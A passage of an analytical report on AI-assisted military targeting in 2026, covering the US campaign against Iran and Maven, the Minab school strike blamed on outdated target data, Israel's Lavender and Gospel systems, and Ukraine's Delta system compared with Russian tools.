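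The true number of targets found during the war was probably higher than 4,000. If analysts discovered a missile store on Monday and assigned it to a flight on Tuesday, it would not have counted as dynamic. But some dynamic targets may have been launchers that analysts had known about for years and only needed to locate. Caine didn't break down the other 9,000 or say how long US forces took to hit a target after spotting it. Without those times, the claim that they dealt with new targets immediately is hard to assess.

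### What Central Command said about AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, described its use of AI in a video on 11 March. By then US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He said the tools sifted data "in seconds" so that leaders could make better decisions "faster than the enemy can react" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In a post the same day, quoted by CSET, he added that AI could cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

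Stanley went further in May, telling Congress that Maven and a related data platform had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". That could be true of one step in the kill chain, but not of the whole chain if a person makes the final decision and a weapon then has to reach its target. Speeding up one step could still save many hours. For example, if sorting the data had taken 24 hours, and approval and flight another two, cutting the sorting to seconds would shorten the total from 26 hours to about two. Stanley didn't say which step he meant, and neither he nor Cooper said how quickly Iran could react.

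On the first day, staff under Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, realised that Iranian defences were endangering Reaper drones and other aircraft. They used AI tools to collect and pass on intelligence about the threats so that crews could avoid them. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes Conley as saying that this put people "on the loop", which usually means that they supervise a process instead of carrying out each step. This arrangement is easier to justify for warnings than for attacks, since a false warning may lead only to a detour.

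Critics doubt how much people checked the software's choice of targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, feared automation bias could make approval "a mere formality". *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (New Kerala, 2026) quotes Cooper's response at an April briefing that "humans are always in the loop". Both may be right, because an officer can approve every target while examining few of them. Neither gave figures for how long reviews took or how often reviewers rejected a target.

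In one of the worst known failures of identification in the air, allied Kuwaiti forces accidentally shot down three American F-15E fighters on the second night, Central Command confirmed in Defense One (2026). The crews survived. Caine declined to explain the cause during the investigation, so it isn't clear whether the Kuwaitis lacked data on the aircraft or misread it. Iranian drones and missiles were flying over the Gulf at the time, and crews defending against them have little time to tell friend from enemy.

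### What happened to Iran's ability to respond

US cyber and space forces acted first, to disrupt Iran's sensors and communications. The main attack began at 9:45 a.m. Tehran time. *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (Al-Shalchi, 2026) reports that it killed dozens of senior leaders on the first day, including Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. About 57 hours into the war, Caine claimed that Iran could no longer "see, coordinate, or respond effectively" and that the United States had local air superiority.

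In the same briefing he reported that US and allied defences had already intercepted hundreds of ballistic missiles and that attack drones remained a persistent threat. Four Americans were dead. Within a week Iran had attacked a dozen countries, according to Breaking Defense's *3,000 strikes, 43 ships hit* (2026). It also hit commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war. Stanley thought this was an attempt to attack the computing power behind American AI. If he was right, somebody in Iran was still choosing targets for a strategic reason, or had chosen them before the war and made sure the order would still be carried out.

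Iran's attacks became much rarer. Heinrichs (2026), in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, compiled launch data showing a sharp fall between 28 February and 3 March. By 25 March, Central Command put the decline in missile and drone launches at more than 90 percent. The interception figures are roughly consistent with this. If the "hundreds" of missiles intercepted in the first 57 hours meant at least 200, US and allied defences were stopping 84 or more a day. The White House's total of just over 700 for the whole campaign would then leave about 14 a day after that. These are all US counts, and the two interception figures may not cover the same countries, but a counting error is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

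Iranian launches fell sharply in the first 100 hours, when US forces struck close to 2,000 targets, about 15 percent of the eventual total. Targets prepared in advance probably made up a larger share of the strikes in those hours than later. The early fall is therefore better evidence for the effect of a large, well-planned first blow than for the effect of detecting new targets quickly. Quick detection may have mattered more afterwards, by keeping launches low for a month. If US forces regularly hit launchers within minutes of their firing, crews would have had good reason to stay hidden.

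Caine reported in April that US forces had also destroyed about 80 percent of Iran's air-defence systems, after striking more than 1,500 air-defence targets. Fusion is well suited to this task because a radar has to transmit to find aircraft, and its transmissions reveal its position. Conley's account of a "very hostile environment" suggests that the defences were still dangerous on the first day.

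The effect on command is harder to judge. The White House described Iran's leadership as in "paralysis" after the loss of more than 2,000 command sites. But Iran's decentralised strategy helped its forces keep firing without their central leaders. Iran also named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader on 8 March and negotiated a ceasefire a month later, which a paralysed leadership couldn't have done. Caine may have been more accurate when he called the war "incredibly frustrating" for lower-level Iranian commanders, who had lost many of their communications but evidently still had some weapons.

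### Surprise, air power and numbers

Surprise explains part of the first day's results. The attack came in daylight, and its timing depended on what Caine called a "trigger event" by Israeli forces, with help from US intelligence, though he didn't describe the event. The attackers apparently waited for the right moment, which takes good intelligence but not a short decision cycle, and they could surprise Iran this way only once.

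After that, the loss of air defences let aircraft stay over Iran, watch for launchers and attack them at once. A drone already overhead also shortens the time needed to collect data. Air superiority and fusion therefore made each other more valuable, and the 4,000 dynamic targets probably resulted from both.

The size of the force also mattered. Central Command called it the largest regional concentration of American firepower in a generation, with two carrier groups and hundreds of fighters. Israel flew hundreds of sorties of its own in the first days. The US totals exclude Israel's targets, although hitting them affected Iran's ability to respond. CSIS credited Maven with a tenfold gain in daily targets without adjusting for the number of aircraft.

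Maven probably contributed most to coordinating so many strikes and to attacking targets that appeared later. The killing of leaders and the sharp early fall in launches seem to have resulted more from preparation, surprise and numbers than from Maven. This judgement can only be rough without records of how long each launcher survived after firing and how often US forces destroyed launchers before they could fire at all.

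### From ceasefire to stalemate

On 4 March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said America was "winning decisively", according to a transcript from Iran Watch. When the ceasefire came on 8 April, the White House said the 38-day campaign had stayed within its forecast of four to six weeks, and that Iran had agreed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil. Caine said the military's three objectives were to destroy Iran's missiles and drones, its navy, and the defence industry that could replace them. "We met every military objective," Cooper told senators in May, according to Jewish Insider's *Iranian capabilities severely degraded, CENTCOM head testifies* (2026).

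The damage was severe, though officials' figures variously count what was destroyed, damaged or attacked. Cooper told the senators that the campaign had destroyed 90 percent of Iran's defence industry, but wrote in his testimony that more than 85 percent was "damaged or destroyed" (CBS News, 2026). Caine had said that US forces and their partners "attacked" about 90 percent of the weapons factories. Cooper also conceded that Iran kept "a very moderate, if not small, capability" to strike its neighbours (Air Force Times, *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says*, 2026).

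Iran still had enough left to deny the United States the settlement it wanted. Talks failed in April, and the US Navy blockaded Iran. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, but they were soon attacking each other again. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported that they had agreed to stop. A round of talks in Doha then ended on 1 July with no sign of progress towards a lasting peace, according to The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed a week later after Iranian attacks on merchant ships.

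Al-Shalchi found that Iran was still keeping the strait largely shut in late August and could still threaten Israel and the Gulf states. Geo News' *Qatar seeks Iran talks as US doubles down on sanctions* (2026) reported that by then the United States had halted its attacks and seemed to be relying on economic pressure. In November the United States and Iran were negotiating quietly, and Trump called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). The two sides had still not reached a settlement in early December.

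Whether this counts as failure depends partly on the aim. Hegseth denied that it was a war for regime change, though he also told Iranians that "now is your time". Al-Shalchi lists the fall of the regime among the main goals, and the regime survived. Shuker and Milburn (2026) argued in July, in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, that Iran was "dictating the terms of the peace". This overstates Iran's position, since the country was under blockade and its inflation had passed 80 percent by August. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute told Al-Shalchi that the best possible outcome was a compromise without a clear winner.

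The strait shows why a campaign can do great military damage but achieve little politically. Suppose Iran could have attacked 20 ships a day before the war and lost 90 percent of that capacity. It could still attack two a day, and few shipowners would send a tanker through. Caine himself estimated that about half of the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats survived. To reopen the strait by force, the United States would have to find almost every remaining boat, mine and launcher, including those hidden from sensors.

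The campaign also used up munitions that will take years to replace, which raised doubts about how long the United States could sustain another one at the same pace. Faster targeting doesn't help much against bunkers that the available bombs can't reach. Defense One's *'Everybody is going underground'* (2026) reported that in May Cooper asked Congress for more money to counter drones and to attack underground sites.

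## The strike on a school in Minab: old data and checks under time pressure

Less than two hours after the main US attack on Iran began on 28 February 2026, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base, and an American analyst had noticed years before the strike that the site had changed. The missiles hit the building that US officers had aimed at, but the record of what it was contained an error that several rounds of checking failed to catch.

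### The missiles and the dead

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which published its findings in September, interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). It counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile.

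President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that the strike was "done by Iran". The next day Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. ProPublica points out that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault, according to a US official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026).

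The UN mission reported at least 156 deaths. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. Most figures from the first weeks are higher. Bowman and colleagues reported at least 165 dead, and Iranian authorities gave figures of 168 and at least 175, according to Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) and Human Rights Watch.

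Even single announcements were inconsistent. On 3 March the Iranian judiciary's news agency reported at least 110 dead schoolchildren, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. It also listed 26 teachers and four parents, for a total of 150. The UN mission also put the number of children at about 120, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), so the disagreement seems to be mainly about how many adults died.

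### A note in the wrong system

In satellite images from 2013, the building stood inside the military compound. By 2016 it had a fence around it and its own entrance, and an image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had a colourful website and had been online for years. Officials briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school, and it isn't clear exactly when the school opened.

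According to a Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, responded by saying in general terms that its analysts work thoroughly.

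Officers at Central Command then used the agency's outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

This was an easy fusion problem compared with tracking a ship, because the two records described the same building, which never moved. Software should have been able to match them by position, but only if it received both.

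The age of the pictures doesn't fully explain the error either. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that officers used seven-year-old imagery. That would date it to about 2019, roughly three years after the fence and separate entrance appeared. If that figure is right, even the old pictures showed signs of the change, and either nobody looked at them closely or reviewers relied on a label from an even earlier assessment.

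### Checks before the strike

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how US forces normally review targets of this kind. The compound would have been on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers check. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they had noticed something odd, they could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images in detail. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked for this.

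Software is good at comparing thousands of pairs of images, but under that procedure it does so only after a person becomes suspicious. A reviewer who hasn't seen the older images has little reason to notice a new wall.

Another process, target vetting, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017.

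Officials told Bloomberg, for an investigation published on 18 September, that in the last days of February Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to compile targets. General Caine had spoken of months and even years of preparation. Both accounts could be true if staffs had worked from a long-standing list and enlarged it at the end. The quickest way to enlarge a list is to add old entries, because their paperwork is already done.

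In the earlier example, 20 analysts with 30 days to examine 1,000 targets had almost five hours per target. With three days, they would have had 29 minutes. That is still enough time to find a school's website, but only if the analysts treat each entry as doubtful instead of filling in whatever the new strike plan requires.

### Whether AI was to blame

Many critics blamed AI at first, partly because the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had drawn attention to Claude's role in the military. In March, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that people were at fault. They said the military uses AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, but the compound had probably been on a list for a long time. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and software might well have found both.

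Bloomberg's investigation reached a broader conclusion, citing officials on the unpublished Pentagon inquiry who described a "cascade of preventable failures" that included old intelligence and imagery, cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. These officials were closer to the evidence than Albergotti's sources, who spoke before the inquiry's first report and mostly described what normally happens.

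The two accounts may not contradict each other, because "overreliance on AI" could mean several things. If software had picked out the school as a new target, Albergotti's sources would be wrong. But staff may instead have assumed that a system with so many data sources would alert them to any problem, or the software may have turned an old entry into a planned strike so quickly that nobody reopened the file. In either of those cases, people made the original mistake, and their trust in the software helped it go unnoticed.

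The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" could mean finding new targets or ranking ones already on a list, and the reports don't link Claude to the school.

The software's role may be impossible to reconstruct. In March, Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked the US military about an earlier strike that killed a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If that also applies to Minab, the inquiry can identify the faulty record but perhaps not what the software did with it.

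### How an old record gains authority

The targeting files for Minab are secret, but a system that combines many sources can make an old record look more reliable than it is. It could happen like this:

1. An analyst lists a building as a naval facility. At the time, this is correct.
2. The database keeps the label and the position for years.
3. The fusion software imports the entry and shows it on the same map as that morning's drone video. Unless the screen shows when somebody last checked the label, it looks as current as the video.
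4. The software proposes a weapon and a time. The coordinates are accurate to within a few metres, which can make the identification seem equally certain.
5. A lawyer, a planner and a commander approve the strike in turn, each relying on the same label.

By the end, the building has a database entry, a place on a target list, a legal review and a strike plan, all based on one old observation. Treating these as four separate reasons for confidence is the same double counting as in the ship example, with approvals in place of sensor reports.

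A new satellite image doesn't necessarily help. If it shows only that the building is still standing, it is equally likely whether the building is a barracks or a school, so it leaves the probability unchanged. An image of the courtyard can tell far more. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the building has become a school, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that 30 percent of daytime images of schools show people playing outside, against 1 percent for military buildings. One such image multiplies the odds by 30:

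(1/19) × 30 = 30/19, or a probability of 61 percent

The numbers are invented, but they show how much a single relevant image, such as the one from December 2025, can outweigh an old label.

A long target list can also accumulate many outdated entries. If one in 200 listed buildings passed into civilian use each year, about 49 of every 1,000 would have done so after ten years without a check. In Syria in the mid-2010s, US target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

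Showing the date on the screen might not have been enough. CNN reported on 7 July that the military's intelligence systems had flagged the Minab entry as out of date, but users ignored the warnings. The reason is unclear, but so many entries may have carried the same warning that it no longer helped users decide which to examine first.

### Fewer people to check

Before the war, the Pentagon had cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person had the job but wouldn't give the real number, TribLive reported. A former Pentagon employee told the outlet that the military's no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools and hospitals, had long been out of date, and that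 work on updating them stopped after the cuts under Hegseth.

Ten people working eight hours a day for 30 days could have spent 2.4 hours checking each of 1,000 targets, while one person could have spent about 14 minutes on each. The team had other duties and may never have reviewed every target, so it is uncertain whether the original ten would have saved the school. But the school had its own entrance and website, which made it fairly easy to identify for anyone whose job was to look for such places.

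The cuts also affect how one should judge the software, because a tool that speeds up target selection can become dangerous without a large review staff, even if its error rate stays the same. Advocates who credit Maven with saving labour should therefore count the reviewers it still needs.

### The duty to verify, and the unpublished inquiry

Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew under missile attack may have only seconds, but a building doesn't move, and the United States chose the day of its attack. It is hard to argue that comparing two satellite images or searching the internet for the address wasn't feasible.

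The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, American officers were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, but it didn't conclude that they knew the building was a school. The mission has strong evidence of which missile hit the school and where, but weaker evidence of what officers knew, since images and munition fragments can't establish that.

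A White House spokesperson accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission's report isn't legally binding, but courts could eventually use its findings.

The Pentagon could resolve much of this by releasing its own inquiry. An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a first version in April, but Central Command then kept the report, members of Congress told Egypt Independent. The military also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to a CNN report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An American official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence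 almost at once that it had struck the site of the school. By late September, the military had still published no findings.

The public therefore doesn't know who failed to verify the data, whether anyone requested vetting, or what Maven showed its users. It also doesn't know how many of the campaign's 13,000 targets were based on records as old as this one, so it can't tell whether Minab was an exception or the worst result of a common fault.

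### Could software have caught the error?

Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its procedures and begun to use more AI to check intelligence. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that they want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

This could well have worked in Minab. The evidence was public, and software can search for every address on a list, however long. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would have helped too, and it requires no AI. The case for AI is stronger for changes that nobody has recorded, such as a new fence in an image that no analyst has had time to examine.

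The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 buildings on a list have become civilian, and the software flags 90 percent of these and 10 percent of the other 990.

| Current use | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Military | 990 | 99 | 891 |

The software flags 108 of the 1,000 buildings, one in 12 of which is civilian, so reviewers have far fewer to check by hand. If each flag takes an hour to resolve, ten people need about 11 hours each, but one person needs more than 13 working days. Automated checking therefore makes reviewers more productive but does not replace them. A command that used it to justify dismissing reviewers could end up with warnings that nobody has time to read.

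When the software misses a civilian building, it marks the building as passed, which may ease any doubt an officer had about it. If the software works as well on the real list as it did in testing, the officer is right to be more confident, since only one in 892 unflagged buildings is civilian, compared with one in 100 before the check. But many village schools have no website, and an internet blackout can cut off recent information, so the software may find no sign that a building is civilian.

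If a map listing is enough to take a site off the target list, an enemy could also exploit the check by registering its barracks as a school. Commanders would then distrust such listings, including the true ones. It is better for the software to combine sources that are hard to fake at the same time, such as several years of images showing children arriving in the morning.

Air Force Times cites Maven's published accuracy figures in discussing Minab, but they are of limited use here because they measure object recognition, which is a different task from noticing that a building now has a playground.

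The simplest remedy may be for the software to block preparation of a strike on any building that nobody has verified within, say, the past 90 days. Unlike a warning, which users can ignore, a block would require somebody to take responsibility for lifting it. This would slow attacks on fixed targets, where a few hours seldom matter. Mobile launchers would need a different rule, because a delay lets them escape.

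### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israeli officers said people did check the software's targets in Gaza, but very quickly. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about the Lavender system. They said it rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

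If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. Checking each person's sex would catch the women among them but almost none of the men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve every name on the list in 26 working days, with very little judgement behind each approval.

A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli army chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army's AI had produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war, whereas people had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

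The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have no records of how long the checks took. But the army's denial doesn't rule out their account, since analysts could follow the rule and still spend only 20 seconds examining each target.

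### Early Maven use in Somalia

One strike can't show whether AI increases or reduces civilian deaths overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study that Airwars published in November, examined this question in Somalia. Maven's algorithms arrived at an airbase used by US special forces there in December 2017. Which strikes used them is secret, so the study compared civilian harm before and after their introduction. Harm increased afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

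This challenges claims that AI makes targeting more precise, but it can't show that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths. In March 2017 President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and US forces began to strike more often. Either change could have raised the number of deaths even without Maven. The special-operations troops also disconnected Maven's early algorithms for a time, so some of the later strikes may not have used them.

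Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived but lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

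If Barakat was telling the truth, the detection was correct but the conclusion about who was in the vehicle was wrong. The information was minutes old at most, unlike the years-old information in Minab. Fresh data would have corrected the record of the school, but the commander couldn't determine from it who was in the vehicle.

To find out whether the software made such errors more or less common, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules and in the same period. They would also need to count the attacks that commanders called off because the software had shown them civilians, since casualty records don't include these.

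## Ukraine's Delta system: fast targeting on both sides

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of the argument for speed than the campaign against Iran, in which the side with the faster software also had far stronger forces. Both armies in Ukraine have cut the time between sighting a target and firing at it to a few minutes, and neither has collapsed after almost five years of full-scale war.

Ukraine's main tool is Delta, a digital map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar contacts, radio intercepts, sensor alerts and reports from people. Ukrinform's *DELTA battlefield awareness system helps Ukraine obliterate Russian equipment worth $15B* explains that users can type in reports or connect sensors directly. Soldiers open the map on a phone, tablet or laptop and see what their permissions allow.

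### Who built Delta and who uses it

Delta began with Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014. Their drones found targets, but the coordinates reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone. Co-founder Yaroslav Honchar told Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, that the group therefore created a shared map with money from NATO. Some of the volunteers joined the army in 2016, and their unit developed the first version of Delta, according to Scroll.media's *DELTA Officially Adopted by All Defense Forces*. The unit's successor, a technology centre in the Defence Ministry, still builds the software.

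The army preferred paper maps for years, until 2022, when Honchar used Delta in nearly encircled Kyiv to plot the Russian advance, partly from tips by civilians who saw tanks pass their houses. Ukrainian gunners also had GIS Arta, an earlier program that assigned targets to suitable guns nearby. It could turn a sighting into a fire mission in as little as 30 to 45 seconds, according to New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia*. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered the armed forces to use Delta at all levels, Janes reported.

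Delta's users now range from companies at the front to the General Staff. In June 2026 they logged more than 200,000 drone hits, almost twice as many as in January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. This total includes Russian drones shot down, and units earn rewards for confirmed hits, so they have a reason to report every one. It's also unclear how the ministry counts hits. If the monthly totals rose steadily, there were about 900,000 hits in the first half of 2026 alone. The ministry gives only 820,000 engagement reports for a whole year, though one report may cover several hits.

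### Where AI comes in

Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, far more than people can watch. An operator selects a few dozen that matter for the current fight, while an AI platform called Avengers searches the connected streams for vehicles and other equipment. James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes what happens next in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*:

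1. Avengers flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video.
2. A person checks the image and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps just "car" or "unknown".
3. That person publishes it on a shared layer of the map, with coordinates, time, image and their own user name.
4. The local commander, who already has authority to strike in that area, assigns a crew within range.

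People still do much of the fusion. In the command post that Méheut and Konovalova visited, duty officers typed coordinates into laptops and talked to units over several headsets. The software keeps all reports of one object together, so an officer who clicks on a Russian howitzer can see when somebody first sighted it and which units have attacked it, and can ask the person who reported it whether it is still there. The analyst who noticed the change of use in Minab had no such shared record to correct.

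According to the Ukrainian ministry, Avengers finds 70 percent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video, in about 2.2 seconds each. That is Andreasen's description of the 70 percent figure, and it excludes vehicles hidden from the camera and false alarms. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Delta AI becomes a digital weapon* instead calls the figure "recognition accuracy", which is as ambiguous as Maven's accuracy figures.

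AI also helps some drones follow a target in the last seconds of flight. But it typically doesn't carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking targets, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. In August 2026 commanders were still waiting to test SPECTR, a chatbot that answers questions from Delta's data.

### From three days to two minutes

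Published times for Delta vary widely. A battalion chief of staff gave Méheut and Konovalova the most precise comparison. Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking* quotes Yurii Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, claiming a much larger gain. Ukraine's 8th Corps described the effect of Delta's Target Hub module in Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*.

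| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion chief of staff, in Méheut and Konovalova | From a unit's report to the first artillery rounds | At least 20 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Deputy minister, in Briefly | From finding a target to striking it | Up to 72 hours | About 2 minutes |
| 8th Corps, in Euromaidan Press | Reporting, approval and assignment to a unit | Up to 3 days | "Minutes" |

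The deputy minister's figures imply that the process became up to 2,160 times as fast, while the chief of staff's imply only about four to seven times. The 8th Corps' account explains most of the difference. The corps spent its three days writing a target report, sending it up the chain of command and waiting for an answer. Letting local commanders decide would probably have saved most of that time, even with radios and paper maps. Delta makes this safer because senior officers can see what their subordinates are doing and step in.

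These figures leave out the search before the first sighting, the targets nobody could reach and the shots that missed. In the attack Méheut and Konovalova watched, three drones took off within minutes of the sighting, but the first missed, and the duty officer sent the video to two other units so they could try. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said in 2024 that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 percent. At 30 to 50 percent, a hit takes two or three drones on average.

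### Russia's drones and guns

Russia has reached similar targeting times with simpler tools. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that reached units around early 2024 and whose developer is unknown. A drone operator puts the crosshairs on a target and clicks. Glaz extracts the coordinates and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza calculates how to aim the guns. When the first round lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza calculates the correction. According to CSIS, the time from detection to impact fell from hours to a few minutes.

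In www1.ru's *Reactive Speed* (2025), a Russian rocket-artillery commander claimed that his crew needs up to seven minutes to take up a position and fire. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, an older study by the London defence institute RUSI, found that Russian targeting took three minutes when the system worked and 30 minutes otherwise. According to the study, a shell takes 75 seconds to reach a target 25 km away. That leaves 105 seconds of a three-minute cycle for everything else, so even perfect software could not make the cycle three times as fast.

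Russia still lacks a single system for its whole army. In early 2025 Russian military scholars estimated that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones. Units had coordinated attacks through Discord, a chat service for gamers that Russia banned in 2024. They had also navigated with a hiking app until a copy infected with spyware leaked their positions. In August 2025 the defence minister announced Svod, a system meant to give units a common tactical picture.

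A drone crew with a tablet and a link to one battery can be fast without a common picture. Delta's main advantage over Glaz/Groza may be that a crew can hand a target to others, such as a neighbouring unit with a better weapon, and that planners can see patterns across many sightings. In one case, Delta revealed a hidden Russian artillery crew by combining scattered sightings that meant little individually.

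### Why neither army has collapsed

A faster targeting cycle catches targets that used to leave in time. A howitzer that stays in one place for ten minutes to fire would escape an opponent who needs 20 minutes to respond, but not one who needs four. If its crew learns to leave after three minutes, the gun is safe again, though it fires fewer shells. The faster side still gains from this, but much less than if the crew had kept staying for ten minutes. New America describes Ukrainian batteries that set up, fire and move on within minutes.

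Infantry adapt by spreading out. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes a "kill zone" within 15 to 25 km of the front, where drones threaten anyone who moves. Neither side has been able to mass troops or vehicles within 30 km of the front. Russian attackers mostly advance in groups of one to three, hide, and gather behind Ukrainian positions. Each drone can kill or wound only a few soldiers in a group this small, but the group can't exploit a gap in the defences. Russia took 22 months to capture the city of Pokrovsk.

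Fast targeting on both sides therefore favours whoever stays still and hidden, which makes large advances difficult. It also makes it harder to tell friend from enemy. Where civilians have left, almost anyone in a tree line is a soldier, but Russian and Ukrainian positions are now intermixed, so that soldier could be from either side. Delta's video marks such uncertain objects in orange, but a crew trying to fire within three minutes has little time to identify them.

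A shortage of weapons in the right place also limits the number of strikes. Delta's users add more than 8 million objects to the map each month and log about 200,000 hits, or one for every 40 objects. Many of these objects are probably friendly positions or repeat sightings, so the ratio doesn't show what share of targets escape. But Target Hub can't arrange a strike unless a unit within range has drones or shells. Petrov reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that the minister has complained that older 155 mm shells lack the range to be fired from outside the kill zone.

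Each side also attacks the other's drone crews. By August 2025, Ukraine had begun a campaign to kill the operators of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit. In one 24-hour period in May 2026, Ukrainian forces targeted 117 launch positions.

### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

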